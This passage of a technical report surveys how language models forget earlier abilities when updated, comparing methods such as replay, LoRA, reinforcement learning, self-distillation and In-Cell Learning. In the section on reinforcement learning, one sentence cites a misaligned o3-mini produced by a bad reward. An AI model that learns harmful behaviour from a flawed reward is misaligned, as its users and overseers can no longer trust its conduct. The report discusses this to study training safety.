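FWT = (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ [R(*k* − 1, *k*) − R(0, *k*)], for *k* = 2 to *K*

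The score on task 2 rose from 30 to 34 before the model was trained on that task, and the score on task 3 rose from 35 to 41 before the model was trained on that one, so forward transfer is (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points.

Neither number is enough by itself. The −9 is the average of a 15-point loss and a 3-point loss, and a customer who depends on task 1 cares only about the 15. A method that teaches the model nothing gets a perfect backward transfer of 0, so evaluations must also measure what the model learned. Even when the score on a task is unchanged, the new version can get items wrong that the old one got right.

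A larger difficulty is that a general-purpose model's old task is everything it could do before the update, not a list of tasks 1 to *K*. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 80 billion weights on legal material. Its score rose by 0.4% on a demanding test of general knowledge and by 0.7% for following instructions, but its measured robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. A company that tested only knowledge and instruction-following would have missed this loss.

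Thede and colleagues sort 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 test items, into three groups: what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions such as calling a tool or keeping to a format. Across seven models and two fields, law and medicine, training on worked examples caused the most harm. Training on preferences between pairs of answers caused less, and sometimes reversed part of the damage from worked examples.

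Researchers also disagree about what to count as forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) counts any change in a model's outputs on earlier data. This requires no judgement about quality, but it includes improvements. Thede and colleagues count only changes that make the model worse, and concede that for properties such as answer length, whether a change is worse depends on the application.

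*Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar of 23 researchers. Participants noted that evaluating a model can easily cost more than fine-tuning it. They proposed smaller test sets that keep broad coverage, and methods that infer forgetting from changes inside the model.

Kwapong tested a method of this second kind for cases where the old data is no longer available. When training on A ends, the method saves A's gradient and the 20 directions in which A's loss curves most. During roughly the first 5% of training on B, it combines this summary with B's data to predict the eventual damage to A. When forgetting was slow and the networks had learned A well, its ranking of 100 training runs by damage had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.81 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect. A standard measure that also needs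 no old data reached 0.33 to 0.58. When A was only half learned, the new method's correlation was −0.12, which made it useless. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a large language model.

### Abilities lost and abilities no longer elicited

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that a collapsing score is often a poor measure of what a model still knows. They invented biographies of 100,000 people and trained a language model on them from scratch, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

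Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions did not contain the test answers, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% for the model at the end of that training. The model still had the facts but had stopped using them to answer the questions, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. It resembles the refusals that Guo and colleagues recovered by making a model begin its answers with an apology.

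The difference matters to users only if somebody repairs the model. Until then, the model is right 10% of the time. Preventing the drop in accuracy was also harder than reversing it. Keeping the model's lower layers fixed during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, found a way to separate the two kinds of loss without retraining. They taught three small pretrained models to label the sentiment of a text and then to label news by topic. For an old question *x* with correct answer *y* from the set of old answers *S*, they split the error into two parts:

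−log *p*(*y* | *x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, answer in *S*) − log *p*(*S* | *x*)

The first part, confusion, is high when the model cannot tell the old answers apart. The second, leakage, is high when the model gives little probability to any of the old answers. Leakage rose in all 18 training runs, while confusion fell in 16 of them. In three runs with Pythia, accuracy on the old task dropped to zero because some other word always had the highest probability. When the researchers compared only the two old answers, the model gave the correct one the higher probability 63%, 78% and 81% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so 63% is weak evidence that the ability had survived, but 78% and 81% are fairly convincing.

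Part of the leakage came from the training procedure. To keep the steps steady, most procedures combine the current gradient with an average of earlier ones, weighted toward the most recent. Ruscio and colleagues replayed 13 runs step by step and found that, over each run, the earlier gradients pushed probability away from the old answers while the current gradient pushed it back toward them.

Spurious forgetting can turn into real forgetting if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal representation of French sentences deteriorated only after that point. It recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data before this deterioration, but relearned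 the language much less readily afterwards.

Behaviour and representations appear to be lost for different reasons. In experiments with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues found that a steady push from the new data suppressed the old behaviour, while random variation between training batches slowly eroded the representations. After *t* steps of size η, a steady push moves a weight by about η*t*, but random pushes partly cancel and move it by only about η√*t*. Halving the step size should therefore double the time until the behaviour disappears and quadruple the time until the representations do. Runs at three step sizes fitted this prediction.

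This suggests that one short update may mostly hide old abilities, while a long series could destroy them. There is less evidence for language models people actually use, since Luo and colleagues saw the same separation only in limited cases when they trained small Qwen coding models on formatting habits. At the October 2025 seminar, Gido van de Ven also objected to treating internal losses as minor. He argued that they can be small in absolute terms but just as catastrophic as the loss in outputs, relative to how much the model had learned from the task.

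### Losing the capacity to learn, and keeping facts too long

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. One possible cause is that some weights grow too large. Backward transfer does not detect this loss. In the example above, the model scores 70 on task 1 just after learning it, but only 60 on task 3 just after learning that. Task 3 may be harder, or the earlier training may have left the model less able to learn. To find out, one would train a fresh copy on task 3 alone and check whether it scores above 60.

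The opposite problem is a model that retains something it should give up. If the March library renames a function in April, an assistant that retains the old name will give wrong answers. An unrevised test would count the old name as correct. Harrington and colleagues call the failure to replace outdated facts while leaving the others alone "catastrophic memorizing". Measuring it requires one set of facts that have changed and another that have not.

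### Eight methods on four kinds of change

In a July 2026 study, Harrington and colleagues compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. They turned off its ability to reason at length before answering.

| Method | What the update changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The standing prompt | Proposes rewrites and keeps those that score best |
| ACE | A written playbook | Adds and removes pieces of advice |
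| SFT | All weights | Imitates correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Learns new answers while staying close to its own earlier outputs |
| GRPO | All weights | Reinforcement learning from scores on groups of its own answers |
| SDPO | All weights | Compares better and worse answers of its own |
| Cartridges | A stored key-value cache | Compresses source documents into the cache |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily | Adjusts them for each input and then resets them |

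The researchers tested four kinds of change: new subjects, changed facts, slow drift in the data, and changes an agent causes by its own actions.

The model learned three new subjects in order, with 500 training examples for each: using software tools, answering numerical questions about finance, and answering biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance during the finance stage and lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. ACE was slightly steadier but also lost its gains. Neither method changes the weights, so freezing the weights does not prevent forgetting. A new prompt can drop advice that an earlier task needed, although an operator who kept the earlier prompt can restore it.

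SDFT and SDPO both ended above their starting scores in finance and biology and kept tool use near 55–60%, but SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Scores for Cartridges and In-place TTT changed little or got worse. An answer in the wrong format scored zero even if its content was right, so some of the measured forgetting may be spurious.

To find facts that had changed, Harrington and colleagues compared four copies of Wikipedia, dated from 20 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. Each of the three stages trained on 500 changed facts. Every test used 50 changed facts and the same 50 stable facts, such as the city where Jibra'il Dallal died. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with the right answer. The table's scores run from 0 to 1.

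| Method | Changed facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.18 at the first stage, 0.24 at the third | 0.32 at the first stage, 0.26 at the third |
| SDFT | Struggled to learn them | About 0.30 at the first stage, about 0.15 at the third |

GEPA scored highest on changed facts. GRPO beat the untrained model by 1.6 points on average without a matching loss on stable facts. Cartridges and In-place TTT preserved stable facts best, but the comparison is uneven for Cartridges because the researchers deliberately included articles about the stable subjects in its source material.

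Harrington and colleagues concluded from these results that methods which keep a model close to its earlier self resist new facts and corrupt old ones, but results in an appendix to their paper undermine the claim about old facts. Many differences between copies of Wikipedia are only reformatting or reordered lists. The researchers removed these, checked the remaining changes with a language model, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. On the cleaned data, SDFT and SDPO no longer lost the stable facts in any serious way, which showed that the apparent damage had come mostly from the test.

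Even on the cleaned data, SFT and SDFT still did no better on changed facts than the untrained model. SDPO scored 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 without training, and GRPO scored about the same as SDPO. These are poor scores for any product that has to be up to date. None of the eight methods looked up the answer when asked, although lookup is the obvious alternative for isolated facts.

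In the test of slow drift, the model read American companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on the years 2015 to 2020 in order, with about 500 reports a year, and began at roughly 50% accuracy. With SDFT, accuracy stayed near 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future ones. With Cartridges, it stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GEPA, ACE and GRPO lowered accuracy on future years, and accuracy with SFT remained near chance.

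The 62% is less impressive than it looks. Near the end of the series, only one future year was left to test, with 50 reports, so 62% means 31 correct predictions, when guessing would give about 25. A model that always predicted the same direction would also beat 50% in any year when most shares moved in that direction.

In the last set of tests, an agent carried out chains of tasks in web applications, where each step depended on the one before. In Gmail, it had to create a label, rename it, and apply the renamed label to a particular email. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger, 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model completed no three-step chains without training. After fine-tuning on successful runs by a stronger agent, it completed 40.0% of them, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. Agents can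 therefore learn from recorded experience, but these tests did not measure retention, because nobody checked what else the fine-tuned model could still do. The playbook also came from about 25 to 30 chains with no separate test set, so part of its gain may come from seeing the same chains again.

These results are quite uncertain. With 50 test items and a score near 50%, the choice of items alone can move the result by about 14 points either way. Chance could therefore explain many of the differences between methods, though not GEPA's rise and fall in finance. The main tests used one small model and at most six stages, each with about 16 training steps for the methods that update all the weights. In the three-subject test, SFT used steps a tenth the size of the others' because larger ones made the model collapse, and this may be why it learned so little elsewhere too. Harrington and colleagues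 warn against reading the study as a ranking. Its most useful result is that the same method can do well on one kind of change and badly on another, as GRPO did with new facts and share prices. Self-distillation and reinforcement learning have limited forgetting better in other studies, which the next section covers.

### Whether larger models forget less

Some studies find that larger models forget less. If this were true in general, results from a model with eight billion weights would matter little for larger commercial models. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress during fine-tuning, while larger models kept more. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that, after training on certain language pairs, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights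 forgot much less about other pairs than one with half a billion.

Other studies find no such benefit. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities but lost about as much of them as the smaller ones did for the same gain on the new task. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size between 4 and 80 billion weights. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that larger models forgot more, and suggested that size may help only when the new training set is very large.

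Even the older literature is hard to summarise. *RL's Razor* cites a 2023 study by Luo and others (not the group that studied the two timescales) as evidence that larger models forget less, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists what appears to be the same study as finding that larger models forget more.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing models that differ in more than size. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that larger models are easier to fine-tune when they have trained on fewer tokens. Watts and colleagues found that ordinary models of a fixed size became more fragile the more text they had trained on. A large model that has trained on far more text could therefore forget more or less than a small one, depending on which effect is stronger. The studies also measure forgetting in different ways, from loss on the original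 text to scores on general tests.

Kanan and colleagues say the effect of scale still needs systematic study. The largest model in this evidence, an 80-billion-parameter model trained by Thede and colleagues, lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness while its general knowledge held steady. A provider therefore has no good reason to assume that its own model's size will prevent forgetting.

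## Ways of updating weights that lose less

Researchers limit the damage that new training does to a model's old abilities by including old material in the new training, penalising changes to important weights, training only a small part of the model, or having the model learn from its own answers. Each approach has a drawback, usually that it needs more computation or memory, or that the model learns less.

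### Replay, penalties and adapters

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training, and researchers have used it since at least the early 1990s. If a tenth of the training examples are programs that use older libraries, a weight update that makes the model worse at them also raises the training error, and later updates correct it. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught a model six tasks in a row and found that it retained 19.3% of the first task without replay and 84.8% with it. Replay still worked much less well than training on everything at once. A model that trained on 3,000 facts together recalled 61.2%, while one that learned them in sequence recalled 31.0% with replay and roughly 12% without.

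Replay protects only what the sample of old data covers, and that sample has to grow as the model learns more. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that modern models go through many rounds of training, so it is hard to rehearse general knowledge without disturbing how the model follows instructions. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's open model usually doesn't have the original training data. It can substitute public text or text that the model generates.

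Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not rehearse old data during the new training. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task B:

*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F_i* (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

Here θ_A,i is the value of weight *i* after the model learned the old task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F_i* estimates how much A depends on that weight. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of A's answers, which approximates the curvature of A's loss along that weight. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, moving the first weight incurs 100 times the penalty of moving the second equally far, so training on B tends to change the second weight more.

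The method has to store every weight's importance and old value, and it needs A's data once to compute the importances. It also treats each weight separately, although two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Like the curvature approximation, it becomes unreliable once the weights have moved far.

A LoRA adapter leaves each weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds to it the product *BA* of two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, meaning that *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000. While the adapter is active, it changes the model's answers on old tasks too, so a LoRA-trained model can still forget.

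Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off by training models with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts and then testing them on unrelated questions, with scores from 0 to 1. With very small training steps, the models scored 0.36 on the trivia and 0.14 on the unrelated questions. With larger steps, LoRA reached 0.58 on the trivia, while its score on the unrelated questions fell to 0.09. Full fine-tuning learned about as much trivia, but its score on the unrelated questions fell to 0.05. It could reach 0.65 on the trivia, but by then it scored only 0.01 on the unrelated questions. An adapter therefore loses less for a given gain but cannot learn as much. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 study by Dan Biderman and colleagues, had reached the same conclusion.

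### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Two training methods can reach the same score on a new task but differ greatly in how much they harm performance on other tasks. *RL's Razor* compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from answers it writes itself. The researchers trained a three-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a seven-billion-weight robot controller on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task performance and performance on other tasks.

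Reinforcement learning left the language model's scores on six general tests nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most of all in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss of earlier ability.

The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method produced it. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the updated model π, averaged over prompts *x* from the new task τ:

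forgetting ≈ *f*( E_{x∼τ} [ *D*_KL(π₀ ‖ π) ] ), where *D*_KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(*y* | *x*) log [π₀(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)]

The divergence is zero if both models give every answer *y* the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. A provider can compute it from new-task prompts and a copy of the original model, without any old data.

To test the formula, the researchers trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The network gave its odd-or-even answer by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same curve fitted both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, even when the researchers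 changed which correct digits the network had to imitate. In the language models the fit was weaker, at 71%.

The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives probabilities of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to "9". Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so it can remove the "9" and keep the other two in proportion, with "4" at 0.75 and "8" at 0.25. If the training labels instead call every even digit "8", imitation has to raise the probability of "8" to 1. The divergence from the original, this time measured as *D*_KL(π ‖ π₀), is log(1/0.8) = 0.22 for reinforcement learning and log(1/0.2) = 1.61 for imitation.

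The researchers prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and a suitably simple family of models, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct model with the smallest divergence from the starting model. Large neural networks generally don't meet the conditions of the proof. The proof also uses *D*_KL(π ‖ π₀), which reverses the order of the models in the best predictor, though this version explained 93% of the variation in the digit test.

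A further experiment supports the account better than the proof does. The researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers and trained a network to imitate them. It forgot even less than the network trained with reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore comes from imitating answers the original model was unlikely to give, not from imitation itself.

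Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation in penalising wrong answers, and another 2025 study by Song Lai and colleagues credited the reduced forgetting to these penalties. *RL's Razor* tested this explanation on the chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalties, behaved much like full reinforcement learning, while one that used penalties but took its answers from outside the model behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. The reduced forgetting therefore came from on-policy training, which means training on outputs of the current version of the model.

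Other candidate predictors did worse. Changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55% of the variation in the digit test. The distance the weights had moved explained at most 58%, even when weighted by importance much as in elastic weight consolidation. This may be one reason penalties on weights protect old abilities imperfectly.

The researchers do not know why a large divergence on the new task damages performance on old ones, and they did not test models of frontier size. Their six tests cover knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and following instructions, but do not check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. On-policy training also does not protect against a bad reward, as Wang and colleagues' misaligned o3-mini showed.

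### Learning from worked examples without copying them

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many companies have only worked examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, devised a method that turns such examples into on-policy training. Self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, uses two copies of one model. The student sees only the request, and the teacher also sees a worked answer. Training repeats these steps:

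1. Pick a request *x* and its worked answer *c* from the training set.
2. Have the student write its own answer to *x*.
3. Show the teacher *x* and *c*, and have it compute the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's answer.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's weights a small way, between 1% and 5%, towards the student's.

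If the coding assistant (the student) calls a March library function by the wrong name, the teacher, which has the worked example in its context window, gives the right name a higher probability at that point. The student learns the correction within its own program, so the rest of its style can stay the same.

In symbols, the student minimises *D*_KL(π_student(· | *x*) ‖ π_teacher(· | *x*, *c*)), although in practice the researchers got better results with the two distributions swapped. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method amounts to reinforcement learning with an implied reward for each answer *y*:

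*r*(*y*) = log π(*y* | *x*, *c*) − log π(*y* | *x*)

The reward is positive if seeing the worked example makes the answer more likely.

The method depends on the teacher being accurate and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, a Qwen model with seven billion weights solved 42% of problems unaided. Acting as the teacher, with the worked answer in view, it solved all of them. It could have done so by copying the answer, but the researchers read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in every one. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by imitation.

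Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on chemistry questions and gave it the six general tests from *RL's Razor*. "Restoration" in the table is a second round of training that pulls the imitating model back towards the original on general prompts.

| Training | Chemistry | Average of six old tests | Following instructions (one of the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
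| Imitation | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| Imitation, then restoration | 66.0 | 60.2 | 52.9 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |

SDFT learned the most and lost only one point on average, but that average includes a 7.5-point drop in following instructions, which an assistant's users would probably notice. After training on tool use or medical questions, the average fell by only 0.1 points. When one model learned all three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with imitation it lost each skill once training moved to the next.

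The method also taught new facts. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, which the model had not trained on, and generated questions about them. SDFT answered 89% fully correctly, compared with 80% for imitation and 91% for a model that could read the right article. On questions that required the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and imitation 80%. Removing the worked answers, so that the teacher saw only the articles, lowered the student's score to 75%.

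These results only partly agree with Harrington and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, in which SDFT retained three subjects well but struggled with changed facts. The disasters were new events, so the model had no earlier answers to replace. A method that stays close to the original model may also preserve that model's errors. Shenfeld and colleagues found a related limit when they had difficulty teaching a model that answers directly to reason at length first.

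SDFT also needs a model that learns well from examples in its context window. On the chemistry task, a model with three billion weights did worse with SDFT than with imitation, but SDFT was better by four points at seven billion weights and by seven points at 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but it only covers how well they learn the new task, not how well they keep old ones. SDFT training took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. Some student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, though they had been given no text. The researchers suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training.

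Two other groups independently proposed the same basic method in January 2026. *Learning without Overwriting* (October 2026) examines the theory of self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning for models that learn reasoning tasks in sequence.

### Changing a few memory slots

While on-policy training limits how far the model's answers move, Lin and colleagues limited which weights could change. In a model with 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers, they replaced part of one middle layer with a table of a million memory slots, which store some of the model's knowledge. For each token, the model runs four parallel lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots whose keys best match its internal state, and mixes the contents of those slots into its processing.

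A batch of training text can still read many thousands of slots, and some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. To find the slots specific to a new fact, Lin and colleagues borrowed TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words that are common in one document and rare elsewhere:

score(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σ_j *c*(*j*)] × log [(|*B*| + 1) / (*n*(*i*) + 1)]

Here *c*(*i*) is the number of times the new batch reads slot *i*, |*B*| is the number of background batches, and *n*(*i*) is how many of those read the slot at least once. The background was 1,000 batches of general web text. A slot that all 1,000 read scores zero, because log(1001/1001) = 0, however often the new batch reads it. A slot that only nine of them read, and that gets 0.1% of the new batch's reads, scores 0.001 × log(1001/10), about 0.0046. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the test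 on single facts) and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

Lin and colleagues trained the model on the 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, paraphrasing each fact 64 times to fill a batch. The score on the unrelated questions dropped by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned at least as much with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods. They found a similar advantage when the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia articles.

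The contrast is smaller in absolute terms, because ordinary models of this size started at only about 0.14 on the unrelated questions. The three figures also come from different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, because the researchers used whichever worked best for each method. Sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser.

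The model with the memory layer forgot much more when Lin and colleagues trained all of its weights, so the layer alone did not prevent forgetting. Choosing slots only by how often the new batch read them, without comparing against background text, also did more damage. The choice of background text determines what the method protects. When they used the trivia questions as background, the model forgot significantly more.

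An ordinary model has no such slots, so a provider would have to add them. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models. It again reports fast learning with minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged performance on school maths. It also tests a second way of scoring slots, based on KL divergence, which retained more when the new material gave only a weak training signal.

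Both studies trained models to answer factual questions, which a model could also do by looking up the answers. Lin and colleagues want to extend the method to skills such as coding, where retrieval helps less. This may be harder, because they found that a single fact typically involved between 100 and 500 slots, while a habit of writing safer code could depend on weights throughout the model.

### Blocks that learn at different speeds

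*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger change to the model's design. An ordinary language model has two kinds of memory: a context window that takes in each new token immediately, and weights that never change during use. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes the proposed design as a spectrum of memory modules, each updating at its own rate.

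In this continuum memory system, the model passes each token through a chain of blocks. Block ℓ collects gradients *g* for *C*_ℓ tokens and then changes its weights once:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − Σ η *g*_t, summed over the last *C*_ℓ tokens

Here η is the step size. A block with a small *C*_ℓ adapts and forgets quickly, while one with a large *C*_ℓ changes slowly. If a fast block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it, and training can restore it to the fast block because the slower blocks help set the fast blocks' starting weights. Only the blocks due for an update change at any moment, which limits the computation needed.

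Hope is a model design that combines these blocks with a component that modifies its own update rule. The researchers also converted existing Llama 3 models with three billion and eight billion weights by letting their blocks update at different rates and training them on another 15 billion tokens. They tested the models on sorting text into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of banking query. Hope was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, the same Llama models learning from examples in the context window, and a method with an external learner.

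In another test, the models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The Llama model, which learned only in its context window, lost much of its ability when it had to handle both. Each added level of memory restored some of that ability, and Hope, with three extra levels, came close to its results on each language separately.

Hope's full design drops standard attention, which gives a model direct access to every earlier token, and it is worse at finding exact details in long texts. When it had to retrieve one of several hidden items from 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8, compared with 61.4 for an ordinary transformer and 60.8 for a version of Hope that keeps attention. Hope also uses more memory than some rival methods, which is partly why the researchers left one of them, Cartridges, out of their comparison.

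Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that Hope probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He objected that people still have to supply neatly packaged training data, and that it is hard to tell which of several learning systems running in parallel caused a mistake. To him, a continual learner would collect its own data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was solving. The roboticist Chris Paxton pointed out that Hope models had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. Those figures are for the versions trained from scratch, but the converted Llama models are also small. Behrouz himself doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

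Bing Liu has since become more positive about the field, though not about Hope. He says in the abstract of his talk *Is Continual Learning Easy with a Foundation Model?*, for the ICML machine-learning conference, that strong pretrained models can now reach theoretical upper bounds. The two positions are compatible, because a method can do as well as possible on data prepared by people and still be unable to find its own data.

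### Updates that fit inside the rounding error

Hope requires a new kind of model, while *In-Cell Learning* is meant to leave a released file unchanged. Developers often release models in a compressed form that stores each weight as a 4-bit code, which has 16 possible values, and stores one scale for each group of weights. Compression rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If 0.20 is the nearest value for everything between 0.15 and 0.25, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.20. The range from 0.15 to 0.25 is that weight's cell.

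Liu and colleagues use the discarded range as storage. They train an addition to each weight that cannot leave its cell:

*w_i* = *ŵ_i* + *M_i* tanh(*s*(*BA*)_i)

Here *ŵ_i* is the stored value, *M_i* is the largest safe movement, and *BA* is a low-rank addition like LoRA's. Tanh is always between −1 and 1, so training cannot move the weight by more than *M_i*. A weight of 0.20 might become 0.23, which still rounds to 0.20. The update is distributed as a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original model. Rounding the updated weights with the original scales also gives back the released codes. The researchers checked this for every weight they had constrained.

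The stored file stays the same, but people use a model that runs on the stored weights plus the update, and its answers differ from the original's. Liu and colleagues state that they do not claim the original model's test results carry over to the updated one. An operator can still return to the tested model exactly, and knows in advance how far any weight can have moved. But limiting how far the weights move only loosely limits how much the model's behaviour changes. In one failed run, every weight was inside its cell and the model's predictions were still useless.

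With the method, published 4-bit versions of Qwen and Gemma models learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. In the largest test, a single run on a model with 27 billion weights, recall was only 25.4%, similar to that of a 1.7-billion-weight model under a comparable procedure.

In an experiment similar to the March library case, researchers taught a model eight Python libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on libraries where it had started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on one where it had started at 31.1%. Training loss fell normally in both cases, so it did not show when the model was learning little. The updated models picked the correct parameter name about three times as often as expected by chance, but it is not yet known whether they can write programs that run.

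Successive updates eventually use up the room inside the cells. In task sequences on the 1.7-billion-weight model, the researchers estimate a lifetime capacity of 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task used. An operator can make more room by rounding the updated weights again, but that produces a new file and gives up the old reference point. Across five such re-roundings, the new file scored an average of 0.8 points lower on general tests.

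Liu and colleagues combined all this in a cycle of six tasks on a model with eight billion weights, with replay throughout and fresh rounding after every second task. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but it became worse at learning. Its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 at the start to 0.376 at the end in one run, and from 0.818 to 0.447 in another. Over the whole cycle, scores on three of four standard tests of general ability fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points, mostly with the first task.

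### How the methods compare

The studies used different models, tasks and measures of loss, so the table describes the evidence for each method but does not rank the methods. "Old data" means material from before the update, and the last column gives the largest model in the experiments described here.

| Method | Amount learned | Amount lost | Old data needed | Added cost of serving | Largest model |
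|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Half as many facts as training on everything at once | First task 84.8% intact after five more, against 19.3% without replay | A sample, throughout | None | 8 billion |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Less accurate than Hope on new categories | No separate figure | Once, to compute importances | None | 8 billion |
| LoRA | Trivia score up from 0.36 to 0.58 | Unrelated score down from 0.14 to 0.09 | None | Small, or none after merging | 1.3 billion |
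| Reinforcement learning | As much as imitation | Little on six general tests | None | None | 3 billion, or 7 billion for a robot controller |
| SDFT | Chemistry score up from 32.1 to 70.2 | One point on average, 7.5 in following instructions | None | None | 14 billion for learning, 7 billion for loss |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | At least as much as full fine-tuning | 11% on unrelated questions | A sample, once, to count slot use | A memory layer | 1.3 billion |
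| Hope | Highest accuracy on new categories | Little when learning two languages | None for each update, but 15 billion tokens to convert a model | Updates during use, and more memory | 8 billion |
| In-Cell Learning | 83–99% of a set of facts | Up to 13.7 points on a general test over six tasks | A sample, for long sequences | Adding the update to the stored weights | 27 billion, or 8 billion for the full cycle |

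Reinforcement learning and SDFT are the easiest to adopt because they work on ordinary models, need no old data and don't change the cost of serving, but they make training more expensive. Sparse memory fine-tuning and Hope require a different model design, so a provider would have to choose them well before knowing what the model would need to learn. Several methods can also work together, as replay does with In-Cell Learning.

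For the March library, a company that can run the assistant's programs automatically could use the results as the reward for reinforcement learning. If it has only worked examples, it could use SDFT, and add replay if it also has code that uses the older library.

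## Regression: testing an updated model against the one it replaces

Suppose the company has trained its coding assistant on the March library, producing a candidate to replace the version customers use. A regression is something the old version did acceptably and the new one does not. To find regressions, testers give both versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task. The following results for 1,000 programming tasks are invented.

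| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

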